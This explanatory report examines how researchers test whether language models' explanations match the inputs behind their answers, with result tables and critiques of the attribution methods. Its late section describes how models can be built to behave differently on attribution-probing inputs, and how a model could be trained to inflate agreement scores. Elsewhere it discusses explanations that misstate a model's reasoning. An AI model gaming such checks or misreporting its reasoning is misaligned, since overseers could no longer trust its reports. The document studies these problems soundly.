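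The answer relies mainly on "friends" and the explanation mainly on "hamburger". Multiplying the two columns word by word and adding up the products gives 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.015 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.225. The lengths of the two vectors are √0.42 and √0.325, so

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{0.225}{\sqrt{0.42}\,\sqrt{0.325}} \approx 0.61$$

Admoni and colleagues also use Spearman rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank. With $d_j$ as the difference between the two ranks of token $j$, and $m$ as the number of tokens, the formula is

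$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j} d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The answer's ranks, from highest score to lowest, are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in the order of the table, and the explanation's are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Four words differ by one place and "eating" doesn't differ, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.80$$

Cosine similarity is lower because it depends mostly on the largest scores, and the two vectors have their largest scores on different words. Spearman correlation treats a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. Swapping the explanation's scores for "friends" and "hamburger", so that both vectors put "friends" first, would raise the cosine from 0.61 to 0.93, but swapping its scores for "trying" and "while" would raise it only to 0.62. Either swap would raise the Spearman correlation to 0.90.

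Spearman correlation also ignores the size and sign of a contribution except where they affect the order. In the example, "trying" makes the answer less likely and the explanation more likely, but this affects the correlation only as a difference between fifth place and fourth.

Most tokens in a real prompt matter little, but their order can dominate the rank correlation. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and both vectors put nearly all their weight on the same five, in the same proportions. The other 45 have tiny scores, in a separate random order in each vector. The cosine would be close to 1, but the Spearman correlation would average only about 0.27. Conversely, two vectors can have a high Spearman correlation because they rank dozens of minor tokens alike, even if they disagree about the one that decided the answer. Cosine similarity seems closer to what most readers would mean by agreement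 about which tokens drove an answer, although a single large score can dominate it.

### Cheaper variants

Admoni and colleagues wanted to score explanations on a much larger scale, with a collection of more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so scoring just one explanation per answer would take one processor about 236 days.

They therefore replaced Shapley values with LIME in one variant and layer integrated gradients in another. Layer integrated gradients applies integrated gradients at a chosen layer of the network. This is convenient for text because a word cannot change gradually into another word, but the vectors that represent it inside the model can. Both variants attribute the log-probability of the whole output at once, instead of attributing each output token separately.

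| | CC-SHAP | LIME variant | Integrated-gradients variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to attribute | Each output token separately | Log-probability of the whole output | Log-probability of the whole output |
| Computation per output | $2p+1$ masked prompts | 500 masked prompts | 25 steps from the baseline |
| Baseline | Masked tokens | Padding tokens | Baseline embeddings |
| Comparison | Cosine | Cosine and Spearman | Cosine and Spearman |

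The 25 steps are near the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. Using too few steps makes the scores inaccurate, and a sign of this is that they do not add up to the change in output from the baseline.

Admoni and colleagues ask the model to choose an option and then ask, "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly." They sample five explanations for the same answer, so each question needs six attribution vectors, one for the answer and one for each explanation. Computing all six takes 3,000 masked prompts with LIME or 150 steps with integrated gradients. Each agreement score applies to a single explanation, and another explanation sampled for the same answer can have a different score.

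LIME takes less compute than CC-SHAP, even though its 500 masked prompts are about four times the number that CC-SHAP samples for a 60-token prompt. LIME uses only one number from each masked prompt, the log-probability of the whole output, and fits one regression to those numbers, whereas CC-SHAP computes a separate set of Shapley values for every token in the explanation.

### How the choices affect the score

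The variants also differ in how much weight they give to each word of the explanation. CC-SHAP converts contributions to ratios before averaging them, so every output token counts equally, including tokens whose probability hardly depends on the question. For example, suppose the question words "friends" and "hamburger" contribute 0.30 and 0.10 to the explanation token "good", but 0.001 and 0.003 to the token "a". The ratios are 0.75 and 0.25 for "good", and 0.25 and 0.75 for "a", so each question word averages 0.50. Adding the raw contributions before dividing would instead give "friends" about 75% of the total, because "a" would hardly count.

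Many tokens in an English sentence, like "a", follow from grammar and the words just before them, so the explanation's vector may mostly describe small effects on function words. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for an extreme form of this problem, where the input contributes almost nothing to an explanation token, which they say is very rare. The check does not address the more common case where the input makes a small but measurable contribution to a token, and that token still counts as much as "good".

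Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, call averaging a fair strategy because they expect all tokens to be equally important, but they say they cannot certify that it is better than other options. Their expectation seems doubtful for a sentence like "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", in which only a few words give the reason.

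Averaging can also make contributions cancel. If "friends" has a ratio of 0.3 for one explanation token and −0.3 for another, its average is zero, although it affected both. The T5 test avoided this because its scores had no sign.

Attributing the log-probability of the whole output gives more weight to tokens that depend strongly on the prompt. For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions, so this is the same as adding the tokens' contributions without dividing them first. This reduces the influence of grammar but may give copying too much influence. Admoni and colleagues ask the model to give both the letter and the text of its chosen option. In one example, about sails, the model chooses option D, "windy". Once it has generated the letter, the word "windy" is easy to predict if the prompt lists it next to D, and much harder to predict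 if masking has removed it. The answer's vector therefore probably gives weight to "windy" partly because the model copied the word, not only because the word made the option a good choice.

Both approaches compare only the parts of the prompt that the answer and the explanation share. The answer cannot contribute to itself, and the request for an explanation comes only after the answer, so neither has an entry in the answer's vector. Leaving them out makes the vectors comparable, but in CC-SHAP it also removes information about how much the explanation depended on the question. Suppose "friends" contributes 0.02 to an explanation token, "hamburger" contributes 0.01, and the answer "have fun" contributes 0.30. After step 2, the ratios for the two question words are two thirds and one third. They would be the same if "friends" had contributed 0.20, "hamburger" 0.10 and the answer nothing.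 CC-SHAP therefore cannot distinguish an explanation that depends almost entirely on the chosen answer from one that depends on the question. Reporting the answer's share of the total contribution next to the score would help distinguish them.

Formatting tokens raise a similar problem. Suppose the five-word example had a sixth token, a marker in the prompt's template, that scored 0.6 for both the answer and the explanation. The cosine would rise from 0.61 to 0.80, even though the scores for "friends" and "hamburger" would still differ between the two. Admoni and colleagues therefore keep formatting tokens fixed during masking and leave them out of the comparison. Their main text lists punctuation among the excluded tokens, but an appendix says that standard punctuation stays in because it may reflect how the model reasons.

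Finally, every attribution score depends on a baseline, the input used to represent a word's absence. Suppose the probability of "have fun" is 0.90 for the original question, 0.40 when a padding token replaces "friends", and 0.85 when "colleagues" replaces it. The contribution of "friends" is then 0.50 with the padding token as the baseline and 0.05 with "colleagues". The first score measures the effect of mentioning company at all, and the second measures the effect of that company being friends rather than colleagues. Either baseline is reasonable, but an agreement score reflects only the effect measured by the one used.

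Using the same baseline for the answer and the explanation doesn't remove this dependence. If a row of padding tokens disrupts the model, words that hold the sentence together may appear important for both outputs, raising the agreement score above what the model's use of the content justifies.

### Cost and access

Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP takes four minutes per example for language models. Some other tests of explanations need only two runs of the model, but one that uses a helper model to paraphrase the reasoning takes about three minutes. For models that also process images, CC-SHAP takes about seven minutes per example on a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. It takes about 25 minutes for LLaVA-NeXT, a family of models whose inputs are much longer because they process each image at five resolutions. These times are manageable for a few hundred examples,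 but not for checking every answer from a deployed system.

These methods are also limited by access to the model. CC-SHAP and the LIME variant require the probability of a particular output under many masked prompts, and integrated gradients also requires the model's internal gradients. Parcalabescu and Frank tested only open models, because companies that offer closed models often withhold the raw output scores and because repeated runs through a paid interface become expensive. They add that the method would work on a closed model that supplied the scores. An interface that returns probabilities only for the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because the token that the model originally generated may no longer be among them after masking.

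For a one-letter answer, a researcher without access to probabilities could submit each masked question many times and count how often the letter appears. Counting complete explanations would not work, because the same explanation would almost never appear twice. If an explanation has 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

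## How closely do answers and explanations agree in the models tested?

Answers and explanations agree only weakly in most of the models tested. Average agreement is usually between −0.3 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The evidence comes from two collections of scores for text-only models and one study of models that also take images. None of this work establishes what score a faithful explanation would get, so comparisons between models, tasks and methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

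### Base models and chat models

Parcalabescu and Frank computed CC-SHAP for 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and called the collection the Comparative Consistency Bank. Ten of the models form five pairs, each with a base model trained only to continue text and a chat version trained further to follow instructions. The eleventh is GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. Two of the tasks are E-SNLI and ComVE. The other three are working out what a pronoun refers to, judging what caused an event, and putting five objects in order from a set of clues. The table gives the scores for post-hoc explanations, and its last column averages the five tasks.

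| Model | E-SNLI | Pronouns | ComVE | Causes | Ordering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
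| Mistral 7B chat | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Falcon 7B chat | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Falcon 40B chat | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

For Llama 2 and Mistral, the chat version scores higher than its base model in all 15 comparisons, and the score usually changes from negative to positive. A negative score means that, on balance, the words that made the answer more likely made the explanation less likely. Parcalabescu and Frank saw no clear difference between the base and chat versions of Falcon. For post-hoc explanations, this is true only of the 40B model, since the 7B chat version scores higher than its base model on every task. With chains of thought, the 7B chat version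 scores lower than its base model on four of the five tasks.

Chat training might make a model use the same evidence for its answer and its explanation, but the gap could also have more mundane causes. A base model may not treat "Why did you choose (A)?" as a question about its own answer. When asked which statement about lobsters goes against common sense, the base version of Llama 2 13B chose (A), that they live in the ocean. It then explained that lobsters living in the mountains goes against common sense, which is a reason to choose (B). The prompts for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also contain instruction markers that the base versions' prompts lack. If any of these markers counted as part of the question, they alone could raise the cosine.

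Many of the answers were little better than guesses. On E-SNLI, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, six of the 11 models were right 33% of the time or less. A guess may depend on something like a preference for one option letter and hardly at all on the content of the question. Since CC-SHAP rescales even tiny contributions, it may then compare the explanation with a vector that is mostly noise.

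The highest score overall, 0.35, is for GPT-2's chains of thought on ComVE. GPT-2 answered 49% of those two-option questions correctly, and its post-hoc score on the same task was 0.00. Parcalabescu and Frank describe the scores for the two kinds of explanation as very close, but this seems true only of the overall trends. Across the 55 combinations of model and task, the two scores differ by 0.10 on average, about the size of a typical score. Falcon 40B scores 0.20 on the pronoun task with post-hoc explanations and −0.21 with chains of thought.

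A score of 0.18 is also hard to interpret because sampling noise may have lowered it. As a cosine, it corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, close to the 90 degrees between vectors that have nothing in common. CC-SHAP estimates each Shapley value from a small random sample of masked prompts, and random errors pull a cosine towards zero. If noise made up half the squared length of each vector, two outputs that depended on the question in exactly the same way would score only about 0.5. Repeating the experiment would not reveal this, because the noise would lower the average every time. Estimating the answer's vector twice and comparing the results would be a useful check. If the two estimates agreed only weakly, a low score for the explanation would be little evidence that it depended on the question differently from the answer.

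### Eighty-five thousand decisions

The second collection is much larger but covers fewer models. Admoni and colleagues built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The questions come from four multiple-choice datasets. ECQA and CODAH test common sense, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC contain school science questions.

The four datasets have a total of 21,445 questions. Counting each question once for each model and each attribution method gives 85,780, so the advertised figure of more than 85,000 decisions seems to include the same question up to four times. The sample is still large, and having five explanations for each answer makes it possible to see how much agreement depends on which one is sampled.

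The next table gives the scores for the 8B model. Each cell has the mean over the five explanations, followed by the average score of the worst and the best of the five. The published results include no integrated-gradients scores for this model on CODAH.

| Dataset | LIME, cosine | LIME, Spearman | Integrated gradients, cosine | Integrated gradients, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.082 (0.077 to 0.087) | 0.185 (0.051 to 0.318) | 0.017 (0.014 to 0.020) | 0.417 (0.338 to 0.491) |
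| ARC-Easy | 0.142 (0.133 to 0.150) | 0.124 (−0.011 to 0.258) | 0.018 (0.015 to 0.021) | 0.464 (0.388 to 0.534) |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.161 (0.151 to 0.171) | 0.115 (−0.018 to 0.247) | 0.017 (0.014 to 0.019) | 0.449 (0.371 to 0.521) |
| CODAH | 0.137 (0.129 to 0.145) | 0.200 (0.071 to 0.327) | – | – |

How closely answers and explanations agree depends on the similarity measure and the attribution method. For the 8B model on ECQA, cosine similarity is about five times higher with LIME than with integrated gradients, while Spearman correlation is more than twice as high with integrated gradients as with LIME. The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders on all three datasets with results for both methods for the 8B model, and on three of the four for the 3B model. On ECQA, the 3B model scores higher with integrated gradients on both measures.

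Part of the difference between the methods may come from the model builds. Admoni and colleagues used a speed-optimised build for LIME and Meta's original release for integrated gradients. They describe the weights as identical and the differences in decoding as minor, but the 8B model's accuracy on ECQA was 71.1% with one build and 66.5% with the other. The two methods were therefore applied to somewhat different sets of answers. This doesn't explain the reversal, though, because within each method the cosine and the Spearman correlation come from the same vectors.

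With integrated gradients, the high Spearman correlations could come mostly from the order of minor tokens, which may have little to do with the reasons for the answer. Because the method multiplies each gradient by the token's distance from the baseline, some tokens may rank high for almost any output. One could test this by comparing the answer's importance vector with that of an unrelated sentence given the same question, but Admoni and colleagues report no such control. If the unrelated sentence also scored about 0.4, a correlation of that size would not be evidence that an explanation reflects the reasons for the answer.

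### Is Spearman correlation the better measure?

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation to the cosine similarity that CC-SHAP uses, partly because they report consistently higher Spearman scores. They take this as evidence that models preserve the ranking of the input tokens better than the size of their contributions. However, in their own LIME results for the 8B model, cosine similarity is higher than Spearman correlation on both ARC datasets, for instance 0.161 against 0.115 on ARC-Challenge. The two statistics also measure different things, so a higher score on one does not mean more agreement than a lower score on the other.

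Their main reason is that Spearman correlation separates the five explanations better. On ECQA with LIME, the best and worst explanations for an answer differ by 0.27 in Spearman correlation but only 0.01 in cosine. They conclude that Spearman correlation is more sensitive to the quality of an explanation, and they plot the scores by rank to show the gaps between the best, middle and worst explanations. But they rank the explanations by the agreement scores themselves, not by an independent judgement of quality, and sorting any five different numbers would also produce gaps between the ranks.

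A wide spread can also come from noise. A bathroom scale that gives a different weight every time you step on it has a wide spread too. Suppose the explanation's ranking of the question's tokens had no relation to the answer's ranking. For a prompt of $m$ tokens, the Spearman correlation would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m-1}}$$

The largest and smallest of five independent draws from a normal distribution differ by about 2.33 standard deviations on average. If a short question with its options and instructions takes 70 tokens, which seems a reasonable guess, five random rankings would produce an average gap of 2.33/√69, or about 0.28.

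The gap that Admoni and colleagues measured with LIME is between 0.25 and 0.27 for both models on all four datasets, about as wide as chance would produce. LIME masks prompts at random, so running it again on the same explanation would give a somewhat different score. Integrated gradients uses no random sampling, and its gaps are narrower, at 0.15 to 0.18. This fits the idea that sampling noise widens LIME's gap, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

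The Spearman scores average 0.12 to 0.22 over thousands of questions, well above zero, so the two rankings are somewhat related. The calculation shows only that the spread across the five explanations, which is the main argument for Spearman correlation, would look much the same if the differences between them were random. Scoring one explanation five times with fresh LIME samples would show how much of the spread comes from LIME's sampling rather than from the explanations themselves.

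Admoni and colleagues also give an example in which the difference in scores looks meaningful, though one pair of explanations is weak evidence. The 3B model answered a question about sails with "windy". The highest-scoring explanation, with a Spearman correlation of 0.25, said that wind fills the sails, while the lowest-scoring one, at 0.08, focused on calm seas. The first is certainly the better reason, but that makes it more plausible and doesn't show which explanation is closer to how the model chose "windy".

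The cosine's spread may be narrow only because the few tokens that dominate it have similar scores for all five explanations, so the narrow spread isn't evidence in its favour either. Choosing between the two measures would require testing them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Until that is possible, it seems best to report both, especially as they can rank two attribution methods in opposite orders.

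### Right and wrong answers

Agreement is almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. On ECQA, the 8B model's average Spearman correlation is 0.186 when the answer is right and 0.182 when it is wrong. The 3B model's is 0.223 in both cases. Across the two models and four datasets, the largest difference is 0.011 for Spearman correlation and 0.010 for cosine similarity, and neither correct nor incorrect answers consistently score higher. Admoni and colleagues conclude that agreement is largely independent of accuracy.

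A measure of faithfulness could well behave this way, since a model's explanation can reflect the basis for a wrong answer as accurately as the basis for a correct one. But a measure that mostly picked up noise or the layout of the prompt would behave the same way. Agreement therefore can't be used to detect wrong answers, at least for these models and questions.

The pattern is less consistent across models, and large gains in accuracy can leave agreement almost unchanged. On ComVE, chat training raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B from 49% to 94%, but its CC-SHAP score rose only from −0.04 to 0.02. Mistral's accuracy rose from 65% to 94% and its score from −0.09 to 0.11. Falcon 40B's accuracy rose from 62% to 91% with no real change in its score.

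### Models that also see images

Vision-language models allow a coarser comparison, between the image as a whole and the text as a whole. Parcalabescu and Frank tested four open models with 7 billion parameters each, usually on 100 random examples per dataset. They divided each image into patches, computed Shapley values for the patches and the text tokens together, and averaged the normalised contributions over the output as in CC-SHAP. With $c_j$ as the resulting contribution of input token or patch $j$, the share of the text is

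$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |c_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |c_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |c_j|}$$

The first three columns of numbers in the table are for VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs that the model answers in its own words. The last column is the average for VALSE, a benchmark in which the model chooses between a correct caption and one with a small error. All the explanations are post-hoc.

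| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | CC-SHAP, VQA | CC-SHAP, VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

All four models relied mostly on the text, and all four gave the image more weight in their explanations than in their answers. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the image's share rose from 3% in answers to 31% in explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely uses the image to answer would use it to explain an answer it has already given. They report a larger shift with chains of thought than with post-hoc explanations. The difference is clear on VALSE, where BakLLaVA's text share is 71% for post-hoc explanations and 64% for chains of thought, but on VQA the two kinds of explanation differ by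 no more than two points for any model.

One possible reason is that the models guess the answer from the wording of the question and then describe the picture as if they had looked at it first, which would be a failure of faithfulness. But explanations also tend to describe the scene, and a description needs the image whatever the answer was based on. When BakLLaVA was asked where a horse was, it answered "On sidewalk", and the image made up 10% of the contributions. The image's share was 36% for the explanation, which mentioned the rider, a buggy, several cars and the traffic lights. Parcalabescu and Frank rule out the length of the explanation as the cause because they used similar numbers of text tokens and image patches, but this does not control for what the explanation is about.

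The shift towards the image also only partly explains the CC-SHAP scores. On VQA, BakLLaVA's text share fell by 24 points and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's by only 5, yet BakLLaVA has the higher score. The two models can differ in which words or patches they use, as well as in how much weight they give the image.

The type of task matters at least as much as the model. BakLLaVA scores 0.22 on the free-form questions of VQA and −0.04 on the multiple-choice questions of VALSE, and mPLUG-Owl3 scores 0.43 and 0.12. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, whereas a free-form answer consists of ordinary words, like the explanation. That similarity in wording may be enough to make the answer and explanation draw on the input in more similar ways. The effect of task type complicates the conclusion that most of these models are less self-consistent than text-only ones. mPLUG-Owl3's scores on VQA and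 on GQA (0.47), which also has free-form questions, are higher than any in the Comparative Consistency Bank. The slightly negative averages on VALSE are below those of the text-only chat models but no worse than those of the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

On both VQA and GQA, the four models rank in the same order by CC-SHAP as by accuracy. Accuracy on VQA ranged from 39% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral to 86% for mPLUG-Owl3. With only four models, the matching order could be a coincidence, and it doesn't hold on easier tasks. All four models chose the right caption for MSCOCO photographs at least 99% of the time, but their CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.15.

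### Larger and newer models

Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size among models of 7, 13 and 40 billion parameters, but say they could not rule one out. Their data allow few clean comparisons. On the five-task averages, the larger model in a family scores clearly higher for the chat version of Llama 2 and the base version of Falcon, but slightly lower for the base version of Llama 2 and the chat version of Falcon.

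Which Llama 3 model scores higher depends on the attribution method. With LIME, the 3B model has the higher average Spearman correlation on three of the four datasets. With integrated gradients, the 8B model has the higher average on all three datasets where both have scores. Admoni and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B, from a different family, on ECQA. Before further training, its worst and best explanations had average Spearman correlations of 0.108 and 0.370, close to those of the two Llama models with LIME.

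All these scores come from open models with at most 40 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. They don't cover the much larger commercial models that most people now use, and they aren't a firm basis for guessing whether agreement is higher or lower in those models.

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, makes its explanations less faithful. They used CC-SHAP as one of their faithfulness metrics and studied six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Across their metrics, average faithfulness fell by at most 3.9%, and it fell less in the larger models. These figures show how much faithfulness changes under quantisation, not how closely answers and explanations agree to begin with. They are somewhat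 reassuring about the image results, because Parcalabescu and Frank had to quantise the LLaVA-NeXT models to fit them into memory. A change of a few percent would be far too small to explain the differences between those models.

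## Do attribution scores show which inputs a model used?

Attribution scores do not reliably show which inputs a model used, and errors in either of the two vectors being compared affect the agreement score. Suppose T5 output "have fun" because of grammar, but the attribution method wrongly put the answer's weight on "friends". An explanation that depended on "friends" would then get a high agreement score for the wrong reason. Some known errors are mathematical and would remain even if researchers could compute every score exactly. Others appear only when a method runs on a real network.

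### Opposite behaviour with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common readings of attribution scores can be wrong for any method that is complete and linear. One is that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the model's output. The other is that the output doesn't depend on a feature with a score of zero. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients are not complete, and LIME usually isn't either.

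Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a simple example of a misleading score. The model has one input, and its output is

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

The baseline is a normal distribution of inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, over which the output averages 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, so completeness requires a score of 2. The output peaks at $x = 1$, so any change in $x$ lowers it, although a user who saw the large positive score might expect a higher $x$ to raise it.

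With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline, so the slope at the input doesn't affect it. Two models can both have a score of 2 at $x = 1$, even though one's output is rising there and the other's is falling, if they have the same output at that point and the same average.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which is true of neural networks beyond toy size. Then, for every score and every pattern of behaviour near the input, the class contains a model with that score and that behaviour. A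 user who tries to tell two patterns apart from the scores alone faces the limit

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a pattern that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the user does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

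Worst cases may be rare among the networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then found the true answers by changing the feature in small steps and running the network each time. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the image datasets.

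None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to words. It is proved for continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or masked has two. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using Shapley values to learn the effect of deleting "friends" from the hamburger question. It seems more relevant to the effect of replacing "friends" with another word, because the vocabulary has thousands of alternatives and the padding token is only one of them. Readers of an explanation usually care about replacements. Someone told that the company of friends was the reason for an answer will want to know whether colleagues or strangers would have led to the same one.

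The better results for gradients and LIME don't transfer easily either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly detects sensitivity to small enough changes, but the change from "friends" to another word can't be made arbitrarily small. Their version of LIME made small random changes to the feature values, whereas the version Admoni and colleagues used replaced whole tokens with padding.

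Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, which has ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly, detecting sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. Testing words could take far fewer. A researcher could replace "friends" with "colleagues", "strangers" and "relatives", and record how the probabilities of the original answer and the original explanation change. This would directly compare how the two outputs respond to changes in that word, but it would miss any word the researcher did not think to replace.

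### How Shapley values divide credit

Shapley values also depend on which features count as separate players. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a feature that always duplicates an existing one. The two-word hamburger example, with the same invented probabilities, illustrates the effect. Suppose the question now says "with friends and pals", and that either "friends" or "pals" alone has the same effect as both together. The Shapley values change as follows.

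| Word | Original question | With the synonym |
|---|---|---|
| hamburger | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| friends | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| pals | – | 0.18 |

The model's output on the full question is the same as before, and the total is still 0.60, apart from rounding, but "hamburger" now ranks first.

Synonyms in a question can lower an agreement score. Suppose the explanation's probability depends on "hamburger" and "friends" in the same proportions as the original answer, but not on "pals", because the explanation repeats the word "friends". The cosine similarity of the two vectors is then 0.77, but it would be 1 if the question didn't include "pals". Both outputs still depend on the food and the company, and the score falls only because the question mentions the company twice.

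Interactions between words cause a different problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Each feature's Shapley value is $f(x)/d$, whatever the individual values are. Similarly, if three words make an answer more likely than at the baseline only when all three are present, each word gets a third of the credit, even though removing any one would undo the whole rise. Each word would also get a third if it contributed a third of the rise independently of the others, but removing one would then undo only a third of the rise. The two attribution vectors would be identical, so an answer that works one way and an explanation that works the other would agree perfectly.

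In a model that adds up its features, with no interactions, Shapley values behave as most people would expect. If the features are independent, each one's score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. This is some defence of the method, but a weak one for language models, where a word's effect nearly always depends on the words around it.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and non-zero for features that are irrelevant. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, with any number of variables, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs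 are all true or false.

A toy model shows how a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature can arise. Suppose it answers "have fun" whenever the question contains "friends" or does not contain "boss", and the question contains both words. The presence of "friends" guarantees the answer, so "boss" belongs to no minimal rule and is irrelevant. Write 1 for "have fun" and 0 for any other answer. The output is 1 with neither word, 1 with "friends" alone, 0 with "boss" alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are then

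$$\phi_{\text{friends}} = \tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{boss}} = \tfrac12(0-1) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.5$$

The irrelevant word, "boss", gets a score as large as that of the relevant word, "friends", but with the opposite sign. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to show. Deleting "boss" from the actual question would change nothing, but "boss" would have prevented the answer if "friends" had been missing, and a Shapley value averages over both situations. The score for "boss" does seem misleading as a guide to which words the model used on this question.

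### Masked questions and altered models

Another weakness of attribution by masking is that a question with many words masked is unlike anything the model normally reads. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. To score the features, the method varies the third while holding the others fixed, which gives the model combinations that cannot occur. The model's outputs on these combinations depend on how it extrapolates, but they still count towards the scores. The equivalent in the hamburger question is an input where "with" and "trying" remain among a row of padding tokens.

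The alternative is to fill each gap with values that are likely given the remaining features. This makes the inputs realistic, but a feature can get credit for helping to predict another feature. If questions about hamburgers often mention friends, "hamburger" gets credit even in a model that responds only to "friends". Filling the gaps also requires a separate model of which words go together, and its mistakes affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between unrealistic inputs and indirect credit a "catch-22".

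A developer could deliberately exploit the unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated on a protected characteristic when the input was realistic but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that the Shapley method generates. The attributions therefore made the models look fair. A similar attack should work on agreement scores. A developer could train a language model to base both its answer and its explanation on the same few nouns whenever it detects padding tokens. CC-SHAP runs the model almost entirely on masked prompts, so the score could be high regardless of how the model behaved on ordinary prompts.

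Gradient methods can be manipulated too. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention work on images and clinical data in which attackers could change a model's predictions and its attribution maps independently. This would matter if a regulator asked developers to report agreement scores, because the developers would then have a reason to tamper. It casts little doubt on the scores of open models that nobody has tampered with.

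Some developers have tried to make masked inputs normal for a model by training it on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing text in which mask tokens have replaced a random share of the words, from none to all of them, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next word. It therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say that this makes inputs with removed words in-distribution "by construction". They also report that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

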